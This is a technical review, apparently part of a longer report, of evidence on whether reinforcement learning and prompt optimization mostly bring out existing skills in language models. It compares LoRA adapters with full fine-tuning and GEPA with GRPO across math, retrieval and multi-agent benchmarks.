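On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. A tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Guessing explains little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its correct solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. Results were similar on programming problems, which are nearly impossible to solve by guessing.

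*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The untuned model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

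Several of the tuned models in Yue and colleagues' comparison came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained all the weights. So even full fine-tuning mostly made solutions the base model could already find more likely, and a small adapter trained the same way only has to match that effect. This would explain why retained gain is often high in reinforcement learning. By contrast, supervised training on a stronger model's written solutions raised pass@k at every k, so the student model had apparently learned something new.

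### Choosing between methods the model already has

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for signs in individual tokens that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already ranks highly. They compared four Qwen base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The base model wrote solutions, and at every token the researchers checked which token the trained model ranked highest. The two models disagreed at 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. Where they disagreed, the trained model's choice ranked about second in the base model's list on average. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

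When Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement, its accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. The accuracies had to match because both models always took their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduced the trained model's text. A more informative test inserted the trained model's choices only where the base model was unsure, whether or not the two disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of four model pairs, came close in another, and recovered a substantial part of the gain in the other two.

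They also trained rank-32 adapters to imitate the trained models' token probabilities, using solutions to only 100 problems. The adapters matched the trained models' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K in all four pairs. They had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base models, or about 20 million for the 7-billion-parameter model. A small adapter can therefore hold what reinforcement learning added, as far as these two tests can measure it. But this could be true whether reinforcement learning taught the model a compact new skill or selected one it already had.

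Their own training method, ReasonMaxxer, is better evidence for selection. It uses a few hundred solutions, all written by the untuned model, to problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and adjusts the model's choices at uncertain tokens. On mathematics tests, models trained this way matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning, even though the method used no correct solutions from any other source.

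In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods the model knew. They trained rank-64 adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve problems in an invented arithmetic with scrambled symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They first used supervised training to teach the model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random, then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

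Models that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95% accuracy. Those that could only work forwards levelled off at about 60%, and those that could only work backwards at about 50%. None of the models that knew only one method invented the other. Since all the adapters were the same size, the limit came from what the models knew beforehand rather than the size of the update. Reinforcement learning also made the models more accurate at carrying out methods they knew, but this contributed less to the gain.

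### Sparse changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, which is another argument that it brings out existing skills rather than teaching new ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged.

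Changing a small share of a large model can still mean changing billions of weights. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 14% of the weights changed, or about 94 billion. The changes were also nearly full rank, so no low-rank adapter could reproduce them exactly. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost identical models that scored slightly higher. But they had to finish the full runs to learn which weights to train, so their result does not give developers a cap they could set in advance.

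Much of the sparsity in weight updates comes from rounding. The usual 16-bit format cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is roughly 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that training produced updates for about 99% of the weights at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes add up, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged share shrinks as training goes on.

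Rounding may be only part of the explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that it exaggerates the sparsity but doesn't cause reinforcement learning's preference for certain weights. Still, the number of unchanged weights mostly reflects how small the training steps are, so it is weak evidence about whether the model learned a new skill.

### Memorized test problems

The base model may sometimes have memorized the answers to test problems without having the skill to solve them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each test problem's text and asked them to continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of the problem word for word.

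| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after the release of Qwen2.5. The likely explanation is that the model's pretraining data contained many of the older problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text.

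This helps explain why rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score, while the same training did not help Llama. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Qwen improved steadily on these only when the rewards were correct.

Many of the most striking results for small updates involve Qwen models and these older tests. They include the four pairs Akgül and colleagues studied and most of TinyLoRA's successes. Training a few parameters may be enough to make a model recall a solution it has seen, so retained gain on MATH-500 could overestimate what a cap would retain on new problems. Contamination does not explain everything, though, because Yue and colleagues found the same pass@k pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, and rank-1 adapters also matched full fine-tuning on that model.

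### Problems the base model never solved

GRPO has an obvious difficulty with new skills, because a problem contributes nothing when all the attempts fail. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but the chance is less than 1% for a problem that it solves one time in a thousand. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore learns mostly from what the base model can already do. This limit comes from the training signal, so making the adapter larger would not remove it.

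Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted a puzzle game, Manufactoria, into a small programming language that was absent from models' pretraining data, and described its rules in the prompt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the problems in one family within 128 attempts. The researchers first trained it with partial credit for each test that a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems. It then improved suddenly and was eventually able to solve all of them.

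This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure, at least with a carefully designed reward. But on a harder family of puzzles, the same approach never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also point to ProRL, an earlier project in which prolonged reinforcement learning helped with letter puzzles that the base model did badly on.

The main Manufactoria experiments do not compare adapters with full fine-tuning, but the skill may not require much capacity. Each step used 768 attempts. If 1% pass, each result carries about 0.08 bits, so those 450 steps supplied at most about 28,000 bits of information about the reward. The partial credit supplied more, but probably still less than the few million bits a rank-1 adapter could store. Even so, training might not find a solution that fits.

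Across five models, Cai and colleagues counted 538 cases in which the base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. They trained each model in three rounds, combining reinforcement learning with 20 to 43 worked solutions per round from a stronger model. The tuned models solved 226 of the 538, but failed some problems that the base models had solved. The combined method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning alone left it almost unchanged.

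Some of the new successes may be due more to formatting than to reasoning. In these tests, a DeepSeek model already trained for long reasoning solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on its first attempt. This implausibly low score suggests that many of its answers were cut off or in the wrong format. The worked solutions also mean that the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues do not say how many weights they trained.

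A model can also solve a new problem by doing familiar steps more reliably. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a billion attempts, so pass@256 is practically zero. If tuning raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 21% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but testing it on the whole problem would almost never have produced a full solution.

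Experiments on combining skills give this account some support. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into a target value and found that the models could also build expressions with structures that were not in the training data.

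Training a model on each skill separately is less reliable. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed at problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two separately trained features, but almost none that required a qualitatively different solution.

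### New facts and unfamiliar languages

Selection cannot supply a fact that the model has never seen. For example, a model that knows nothing about a random eight-digit code would need about 100 million guesses on average to get its first reward, whereas a single supervised example contains the whole code. Learning the code then takes up room in the adapter, as Tan and colleagues measured.

A human language that is missing from the pretraining data presents the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of words and irregular forms to store. Hu and colleagues expected LoRA to fall short of full fine-tuning there. Manufactoria was easier because its rules fit in the prompt, so the model had to learn to use the language but did not have to memorize it. The large gaps in continued pretraining on code and mathematics also fit this pattern, since those datasets contain much that a general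 model does not know.

### How the cost of a cap depends on the base model

An update needs only about 20 bits to select one of a million existing behaviours, but adding a new one requires enough capacity to describe whatever the model lacks. Limiting the update's size should therefore only slightly reduce the gains where the base model already succeeds some of the time, and reduce them much more where it lacks the facts or the method. Even selection can fail under a very tight limit, as when tuning along TinyLoRA's few random directions barely improved Llama and Mistral.

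Tian, Li and Wang (2026), in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, partly test this prediction. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LoRA scored 60.8% on MATH-500 and full fine-tuning 65.1%. On FineMath-Llama-3B, a weaker model at mathematics, LoRA scored 17.7% and full fine-tuning 34.7%. The gap was wider on the weaker model, as predicted, but LoRA's limited capacity may not be the cause. A different add-on, with about 77 million trained parameters, reached 33.3% on the same Llama model, so LoRA's form or its learning rate could account for most of the gap.

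If better pretraining gives models skills that tuning once had to teach, tuning will only have to select those skills, and a given cap on the number of trained parameters will limit performance less over time. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, just as soft prompts had worked better on larger models.

But a stronger base model also has more behaviors for a small update to bring out, which weakens the premise that tuning fewer degrees of freedom leaves less room for strategies that no designer chose. If the model already learned such a strategy in pretraining, bringing it out may take no larger an update than bringing out a useful skill.

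## Optimizing written instructions and a few demonstrations

If tuning mostly brings out what a base model can already do, a page of text might be enough to achieve the same effect. Written prompts once did much worse than training, as GPT-3's result on SuperGLUE showed. Since then, models have become far better at following instructions, and programs now write and test many prompts. Agrawal and colleagues reported that their prompt optimizer GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of six tasks. But the reinforcement learning runs gained very little, and GEPA had more informative feedback.

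### Demonstrations from successful runs

A pipeline can use demonstrations for each of its steps, but most datasets contain only questions and final answers. Nobody has written down the ideal second search query for thousands of questions. *DSPy* (2023), which describes a programming framework for pipelines, solves this by collecting demonstrations from the pipeline's own runs, a procedure called bootstrapping:

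1. Run the pipeline on a training question and record the input and output of every model call.
2. Score the final answer.
3. If it passes, save each recorded call as a demonstration for the module that made it. Otherwise, discard the run.
4. Continue until there are enough demonstrations.

An unmodified copy of the pipeline produces these runs by default, but a developer can substitute a stronger one. The optimizer can then assemble several small sets of demonstrations, test the pipeline with each, and keep the set that scores best on validation questions.

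This works much like a round of reinforcement learning that stores successful attempts in the prompt instead of the weights. It also has a similar weakness, since a run that succeeds despite a useless search query still adds that query to the demonstrations.

### Searching instructions and demonstrations together

The best instruction for a module may depend on its demonstrations and on the other modules' prompts. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced MIPRO, which searches over instructions and demonstrations together. A language model proposes instructions from information about the program and its data, while bootstrapping supplies the demonstrations. With Llama3-8B, MIPRO outperformed the baselines on five of seven programs, by up to 13 percentage points.

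The heaviest standard setting of MIPROv2, the later version, prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations per module. A pipeline with four modules has 18⁸, or about 11 billion, possible combinations. MIPROv2 tests a tiny fraction of them and uses the results to choose what to test next. It divides the combinations tried so far into a better and a worse group, estimates how common each option is in each group, and favours options that are more common in the better group.

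MIPROv2 uses scores to find which of its prepared options work well, but it does not write new options based on the reasons for a failure. If none of the 18 instructions covers a frequent mistake, the search cannot add a warning about it.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA writes new instructions throughout the search and uses no demonstrations. It starts with a pool that contains only the original pipeline, then repeats these steps:

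1. Choose a pipeline from the pool and one of its modules.
2. Run the pipeline on three training tasks, recording the intermediate steps, the scores and any written feedback.
3. Show a language model this record and the module's current prompt, and ask it to write a better prompt.
4. Run the revised pipeline on the same three tasks, and discard it if the average score does not rise.
5. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

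When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the pipeline with the highest average validation score.

The written feedback can be specific. For questions that require several Wikipedia articles, it lists the relevant articles the pipeline has not yet found. For instructions with strict formatting rules, it lists which rules the answer followed and which it broke.

GEPA sometimes revises a pipeline that doesn't have the best average score. Suppose that, of four validation tasks, prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does and more. It then chooses A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. B stays in the pool despite its poor average because it may contain an idea that A lacks.

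Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3-8B. It produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt. But *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little difference on agent tasks between GEPA with and without the rule, and adopted the simpler version.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The main comparison used six tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that require several Wikipedia articles to answer, and HoVer tests whether a pipeline can find the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests how well a pipeline follows precise rules about its output. PUPA tests whether a pipeline can get help from an outside model without revealing private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain math problems. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B.

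| Task | Base | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
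| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task, about six times GEPA's average. MIPROv2 had roughly the same budget as GEPA. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score prompts on the validation set, and reached its best test scores after 79 to 737 training rollouts.

GEPA raised the average by 9.6 points and GRPO by 3.7. With GRPO as the reference, GEPA's retained gain is about 260%, mainly because GRPO gained so little. GRPO added only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, and it lowered the score on IFBench. GRPO can do much better, as in the runs by Kulkarni and colleagues, where it added more than 28 points on MATH to a weaker starting model.

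GEPA's lead also comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer, where it was ahead by 19.0 and 13.7 points. On the other four tasks, its average lead was less than one point. HotpotQA and HoVer are the tasks where the feedback names the missing articles. Picking one article out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, far more than GRPO could get from a single score.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes how efficiently a method finds good behaviour from how much behaviour it can express. GEPA's results are strong evidence of efficiency, but much weaker evidence about whether any prompt could match the best possible weights. The paper also describes a comparison by Chang and Chen in which simple prompt search was competitive, but GRPO did better on some tasks.

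In the main table, GRPO trained rank-16 LoRA adapters rather than all the weights, so Agrawal and colleagues compared two forms of low-capacity tuning. The adapters were probably large enough, since 24,000 rewards carry little information. Their learning rate was ten times the one used for full fine-tuning, which matches the ratio Thinking Machines Lab found. But Agrawal and colleagues accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these were full training steps, the adapters changed only 25 times in the 500-step run, which could largely explain why GRPO's gain was small.

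GEPA also led by a similar margin when GRPO used full fine-tuning on a shorter version of HoVer. This suggests that LoRA was not the main reason GRPO trailed, at least on that task. But HoVer is one of the tasks where GEPA had the largest feedback advantage, so this result does not show what full fine-tuning would achieve on mathematics.

GRPO outperformed GEPA on AIME-2025. The test set repeats each of 30 problems five times, and of these 150 attempts, the base model got 41 right, GEPA 48 and GRPO 57. GEPA's gain was therefore 44% of GRPO's, although GEPA may not have found the best possible prompt, and GRPO may not have found the best possible weights.

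GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 without changing the model's weights. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of that gain. Much of the prompts' content is therefore information about the task rather than tricks that suit one model.

### How much a simpler search can do

Some of GEPA's gain may come just from replacing very short starting prompts. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a much simpler optimizer. A language model writes a prompt from a few randomly chosen examples, and the optimizer scores it on a small validation set. The optimizer repeats this and keeps the best prompt, without analysing failures or revising earlier prompts.

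| Average over the six tasks | Base | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Simple search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.08 | 57.57 | 62.46 | 62.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.20 | 56.85 | 61.14 | 61.14 |

The simple search used fewer than half as many rollouts as GEPA on average. On Qwen3-8B, it achieved 96% of GEPA's gain. GEPA still did better on some tasks, including HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, where it led by 6 points. Giving the simple search six times as many rollouts reduced that lead to 1.3 points. The simple search also produced much shorter prompts, at 591 tokens for HotpotQA compared with 2,105 for GEPA. The equal averages come from single runs, so they do not establish that the methods are equally good. They do suggest that much of GEPA's gain comes from writing a reasonable prompt and checking that it works.

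Chen's base scores also differed greatly from those in the original experiment. Untuned Qwen3-8B scored 47.33 on AIME-2025, higher than every tuned version in the table by Agrawal and colleagues. MIPROv2 raised Chen's base score by 10.7 points, whereas it had lowered the original one by 7.3. The cause is unclear, but neither experiment alone is enough to conclude which optimizer is best on AIME.

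Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, found a similar problem with GPT-4.1. On LiveBench-Math, the starting prompt for their own optimizer scored 58.1, while the one for GEPA scored 40.6. GEPA's best final score was 46.9, so the gap between the starting scores was almost three times GEPA's improvement. On HotpotQA, GEPA added between 15.8 and 19.8 points, depending on which model rewrote the prompt, and MIPRO did about as well.

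Other comparisons also show no consistent winner. *PrefPO* (2026) tested optimizers on nine tasks. Its own method came first on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes a single agent that analyses failures and edits the prompt. It matched or beat GEPA and MIPROv2 on six public benchmarks, using between one seventh and half as many rollouts. Repeated runs showed that the gain from a single run can be within random variation.

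When an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of many prompts, that score also overstates how good the prompt is. In one of Chen's experiments, GPT-4.1 mini with the best of 20 prompts scored 80% on the 15 AIME problems used to choose it, but 48% on the test. If the model had a 48% chance of solving each problem with every prompt, the best of the 20 would still score around 72% on 15 problems by luck. On LiveBench-Math, a larger search raised the validation score but lowered the test score. More rollouts also give the optimizer more chances to pick a lucky prompt, so they don't always produce a better one.

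### How many demonstrations help

Demonstrations used to matter more than instructions. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan et al., 2024) found that choosing good demonstrations often helped more than optimizing instructions. When optimized instructions helped, it was largely because they contained something close to a worked example.

In more recent results, whether demonstrations help depends on the task. Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 mini with and without demonstrations. Demonstrations raised the average score by only 1.5 points. They raised the HotpotQA score from 38.0 to 58.0 but lowered the PUPA score from 91.9 to 83.4. GEPA, which used instructions alone, did better than both versions, and its prompts were about a third as long as those of MIPROv2 with demonstrations.

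Longer context windows let a prompt include hundreds of examples instead of a handful. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on six datasets with 200 test questions each.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 74.50% |
| 100 demonstrations | 76.92% |
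| 200 demonstrations | 77.83% |
| 300 demonstrations | 76.92% |
| 5 demonstrations chosen for each question from a pool of 300 | 78.33% |

Going from 100 to 300 demonstrations made no difference on average. On elementary mathematics, accuracy rose from 54.5% without demonstrations to 62.5% with 100, then fell to 58.5% with 300. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the model did best without demonstrations. The difference between the best and second-best methods was not statistically significant on any dataset.

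Choosing five similar examples for each question worked at least as well as showing 300 every time. The system still has to store the whole pool, though, because different questions use different examples. A hard cap that counted only the demonstrations in a single prompt would miss the rest of the pool.

Demonstrations may help the newest models less. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) compared two ways of searching over prompts for GPT-6 on mathematics. The search that favoured adding examples scored 0.596, and the one that chose changes uniformly scored 0.634. The experiment was small, but it is plausible that a model already trained to reason gains little from a few short solutions.

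### When prompt search fails

An optimizer can improve a prompt only if it can distinguish better candidates from worse ones. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why this can be difficult. They used reinforcement learning to train one model to write system prompts (standing instructions placed before each question) for a second, frozen model that answered the questions.

Suppose the optimizer tests N prompts on a single problem, with M attempts per prompt, and prompt n has a true success rate pₙ. The expected variance between the measured scores is

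(N − 1)/N² × Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average success rate. The first term is luck, which shrinks as M grows. The second is the real difference between the prompts. If success rates are near 50% and typically differ by 5 percentage points, luck outweighs the real differences until each prompt has had almost 100 attempts.

Testing prompts on more problems reduces the effect of luck, but it can also hide differences between prompts. If prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and prompt B does the reverse, they differ by 60 percentage points on each problem. But both average 50%, so the optimizer can't use the average score to choose between them.

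Gao and colleagues found this pattern on AIME, where different problems favoured different prompts, but much less of it on IFBench. So they looked for small groups of AIME problems on which the candidate prompts differed most in performance, and trained on those alone. The table shows results for a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained on AIME 2024 problems.

| Method | Training problems | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
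|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 47.03% | 54.38% |
| GEPA | 30, half for validation | 46.87% | 54.22% |
| Reinforcement learning of prompts | 30 | 47.24% | 54.58% |
| Reinforcement learning of prompts | 2 selected | 54.01% | 62.24% |
| Reinforcement learning of prompts | 1 selected | 47.81% | 55.21% |

One prompt added seven points, but neither GEPA nor training on the full set found it. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that prompts have reached their limit. The successful prompt told the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, and not to summarize them. It did not explain any particular branch of mathematics, so it probably brought out a way of reasoning that the model already had. GEPA's prompt, by contrast, included notes about a specific kind of geometry problem from the training set.

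The benefit depended on which two problems the researchers selected. Another pair raised the AIME 2025 score to only 50.10%, and the best pair for a 1.7-billion-weight model added 1.4 points. On IFBench, training on fewer examples reduced the gain. The 4-billion-weight model improved from 35.0% to 39.5% with all 64 examples, but only to 35.7% with four. On this benchmark, the same advice tends to help with many questions, so a larger training set makes the prompt more general without hiding the differences between prompts.

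An edit that helps one task may hurt another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examined thousands of revisions made by three optimizers. A language model rated each prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant information. Gong and Wen then compared the change in accuracy between revisions that increased a feature and those that did not, adjusting for the state of the earlier prompt.

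On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, asking the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of 6.2 percentage points, and adding irrelevant or redundant material with a loss of 6.0. These were the only two of 60 associations that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. On commonsense questions, the same kind of extra material was associated with a gain of 3.2 points, but this was not significant after the correction. The evidence that the same edit can help on one task and hurt on another is therefore suggestive at best. On mathematics, the base prompts were already about 97% accurate, which left little room for any edit to help.

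Optimization increasingly has little room to improve scores. When Yang and Li tested recent reasoning models, one solved all 60 AIME problems before any optimization. They found no significant gains from most forms of prompt search across eight tasks. Many of their tests had only 20 examples, which is too few to rule out moderate gains. But on a larger test of 190 graduate-level science questions, every method scored between 85% and 87%, and GEPA found no acceptable revision in 28 attempts. The exception was a financial analysis task, where GEPA raised GPT-6's score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. About a quarter of this gain came from a passage that repeated the grader's scoring rules.

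A prompt can contain facts, so Yang and Li go too far when they conclude that prompts can correct mistakes in format and procedure but cannot make up for missing knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write code for an unfamiliar AMD chip, with feedback that included relevant passages retrieved from technical manuals after each error. A single optimized prompt raised the average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4.25% to 26.85%. The knowledge has to be available to the optimizer, though, and it has to apply to new problems. On a set of very hard exam questions, GEPA added notes on subjects such as chemical notation, but Yang and Li found the notes did not help with the test questions.

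Misleading feedback can make a prompt worse. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to buy something because the purchase button is temporarily broken. An optimizer may then add an instruction to avoid the button, which causes failures once the button works again. To address this, Yu and colleagues added a second agent that skips unreliable tasks and shows the optimizer records of earlier successes. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in simulated everyday apps, the success rate was 8.9% with the original prompt, 52.9% with GEPA's prompt, and 68.8% with the prompt GEPA produced with this addition.

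The agent in these tests was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the prompts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them instead, the agent succeeded only 38.0% of the time with GEPA's prompt. Some of the improvement therefore comes from knowledge in the prompt-writing model, which comparing the number of rollouts used by GEPA and GRPO would leave out.

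## Tuning pipelines of several model calls

When a task takes several model calls, improvements to each call can multiply. Suppose a pipeline has four steps that each succeed 80% of the time, so that all four succeed 41% of the time. Raising one step to 90% lifts this to 46%, and raising all four lifts it to 66%. But steps can also interfere, because a new prompt for one step changes the input to the next, which may have worked well with the old input. Results from single model calls may therefore not carry over to pipelines.

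### Rewriting the prompts of agent teams

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, tested prompt optimization on nine tasks in reasoning, programming and tool use. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately and vote on the answer.
- Sequential agents each pass their output to the next.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator hands out subtasks and combines the results.
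- In a decentralized team, all the agents exchange messages before voting, or before submitting the program that passes the most tests.

A version of GEPA rewrote each agent's prompt in turn, using the team's final score and logs of that agent's work.

Averaged over the five arrangements, the new prompts raised scores on seven of the nine tasks. The largest average gain was 10.0 points, on APPS, a set of programming problems. Results for single configurations ranged from a gain of 24 points on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, to a loss of 16 points on MATH. The BFCL scores are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test had only 25 questions and that the 24-point gain came from six more correct answers. The loss on MATH, from 76% to 60%, is harder to attribute to chance, although it is the worst of 45 results.

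In that experiment, the arrangements ran on different software frameworks. Bai and Shi then built all five in the same framework, with these averages over the nine tasks:

| Arrangement | Original prompts | Optimized prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 |
| Independent | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 |
| Sequential | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 |
| Centralized | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 |
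| Decentralized | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 |

Optimization helped the single agent most, but the optimized agent still scored below every unoptimized team. Teams may gain less partly because voting and cross-checking already correct some of the mistakes that a better prompt would prevent.

Gains also shrank as teams grew. On two of the tasks, optimization added an average of 2.4 points with two agents and 0.6 with four, but lowered scores by 0.9 with eight and 2.1 with ten. Much of this decline comes from one configuration, a centralized team answering HotpotQA questions, where optimization added 5 points with two agents but lowered scores by 12 with ten. Without it, the average changes for two, four, eight and ten agents are +2.0, +2.0, +0.3 and −0.7 points. The optimizer revises one agent at a time, and each agent in a large team probably has less effect on the final score, which makes it harder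 to tell whether a revision helped.

GEPA's average gain rose from 1.6 to 4.3 points when agents had to write their messages in a fixed format, with fields for evidence, confidence and the next action. But the fixed format also lowered the average score before optimization from 21.1 to 17.9, so the optimized teams scored about the same with free messages (22.8) as with the fixed format (22.1). With a version of MIPROv2, optimized teams scored higher with the fixed format (24.1) than with free messages (21.3).

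An optimizer can always keep the original prompts, so the losses in these experiments are failures of the search and don't show how much good prompts could achieve. Estimating how much improvement is missed by tuning only the prompts requires experiments that also train the weights.

### Adding weight training

BetterTogether (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) first optimized a pipeline's prompts, then fine-tuned its model on runs that had scored well. Doing both worked better than either alone. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fine-tuning step with GRPO.

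GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, but two runs of a pipeline may call different modules or call them a different number of times. Ziems and colleagues therefore ran the pipeline 12 times on each task and grouped corresponding calls, such as every run's second search query. Each call's reward was the final score of its run. This means a good query gets a low reward if its run fails for other reasons, and training depends on such errors averaging out.

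They tested pipelines for three tasks: HoVer, the privacy task PUPA, and classifying bank customers' questions. MIPROv2 optimized the prompts.

| Average score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.7 | 67.8 | 66.3 |
| Prompts only | 68.9 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Weights only | 69.3 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Prompts, then weights | 72.8 | 73.9 | 73.4 |

Optimizing only the prompts worked nearly as well as training weights with GRPO. It took an average of 1.4 hours on one graphics processor, against 18.7 hours on two for GRPO. But GRPO trained only a rank-16 adapter shared by all the modules, so this experiment compares two small changes and does not measure either against full fine-tuning.

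The comparison also depends on how well weight training with GRPO works. For Qwen3-8B on HoVer, optimizing the prompts raised the score from 60.6 to 69.3, and weight training raised it to 71.0, so the prompts achieved 84% of the gain from weight training. Ziems and colleagues later treated each run as a single unit, changed the loss, and retuned the group and batch sizes, which raised the weight-training score to 75.3. The same prompts achieved 59% of that larger gain.

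Tuning prompts and weights together can also add more than the sum of their separate gains. For Llama on HoVer, weight training alone added 0.7 points and prompt tuning alone added 3.9, but the two together added 8.8. This is probably because the untuned pipeline produced few good runs for GRPO to learn from, and better prompts produced more. Scores varied by one to three points between random seeds, so the exact gains are uncertain.

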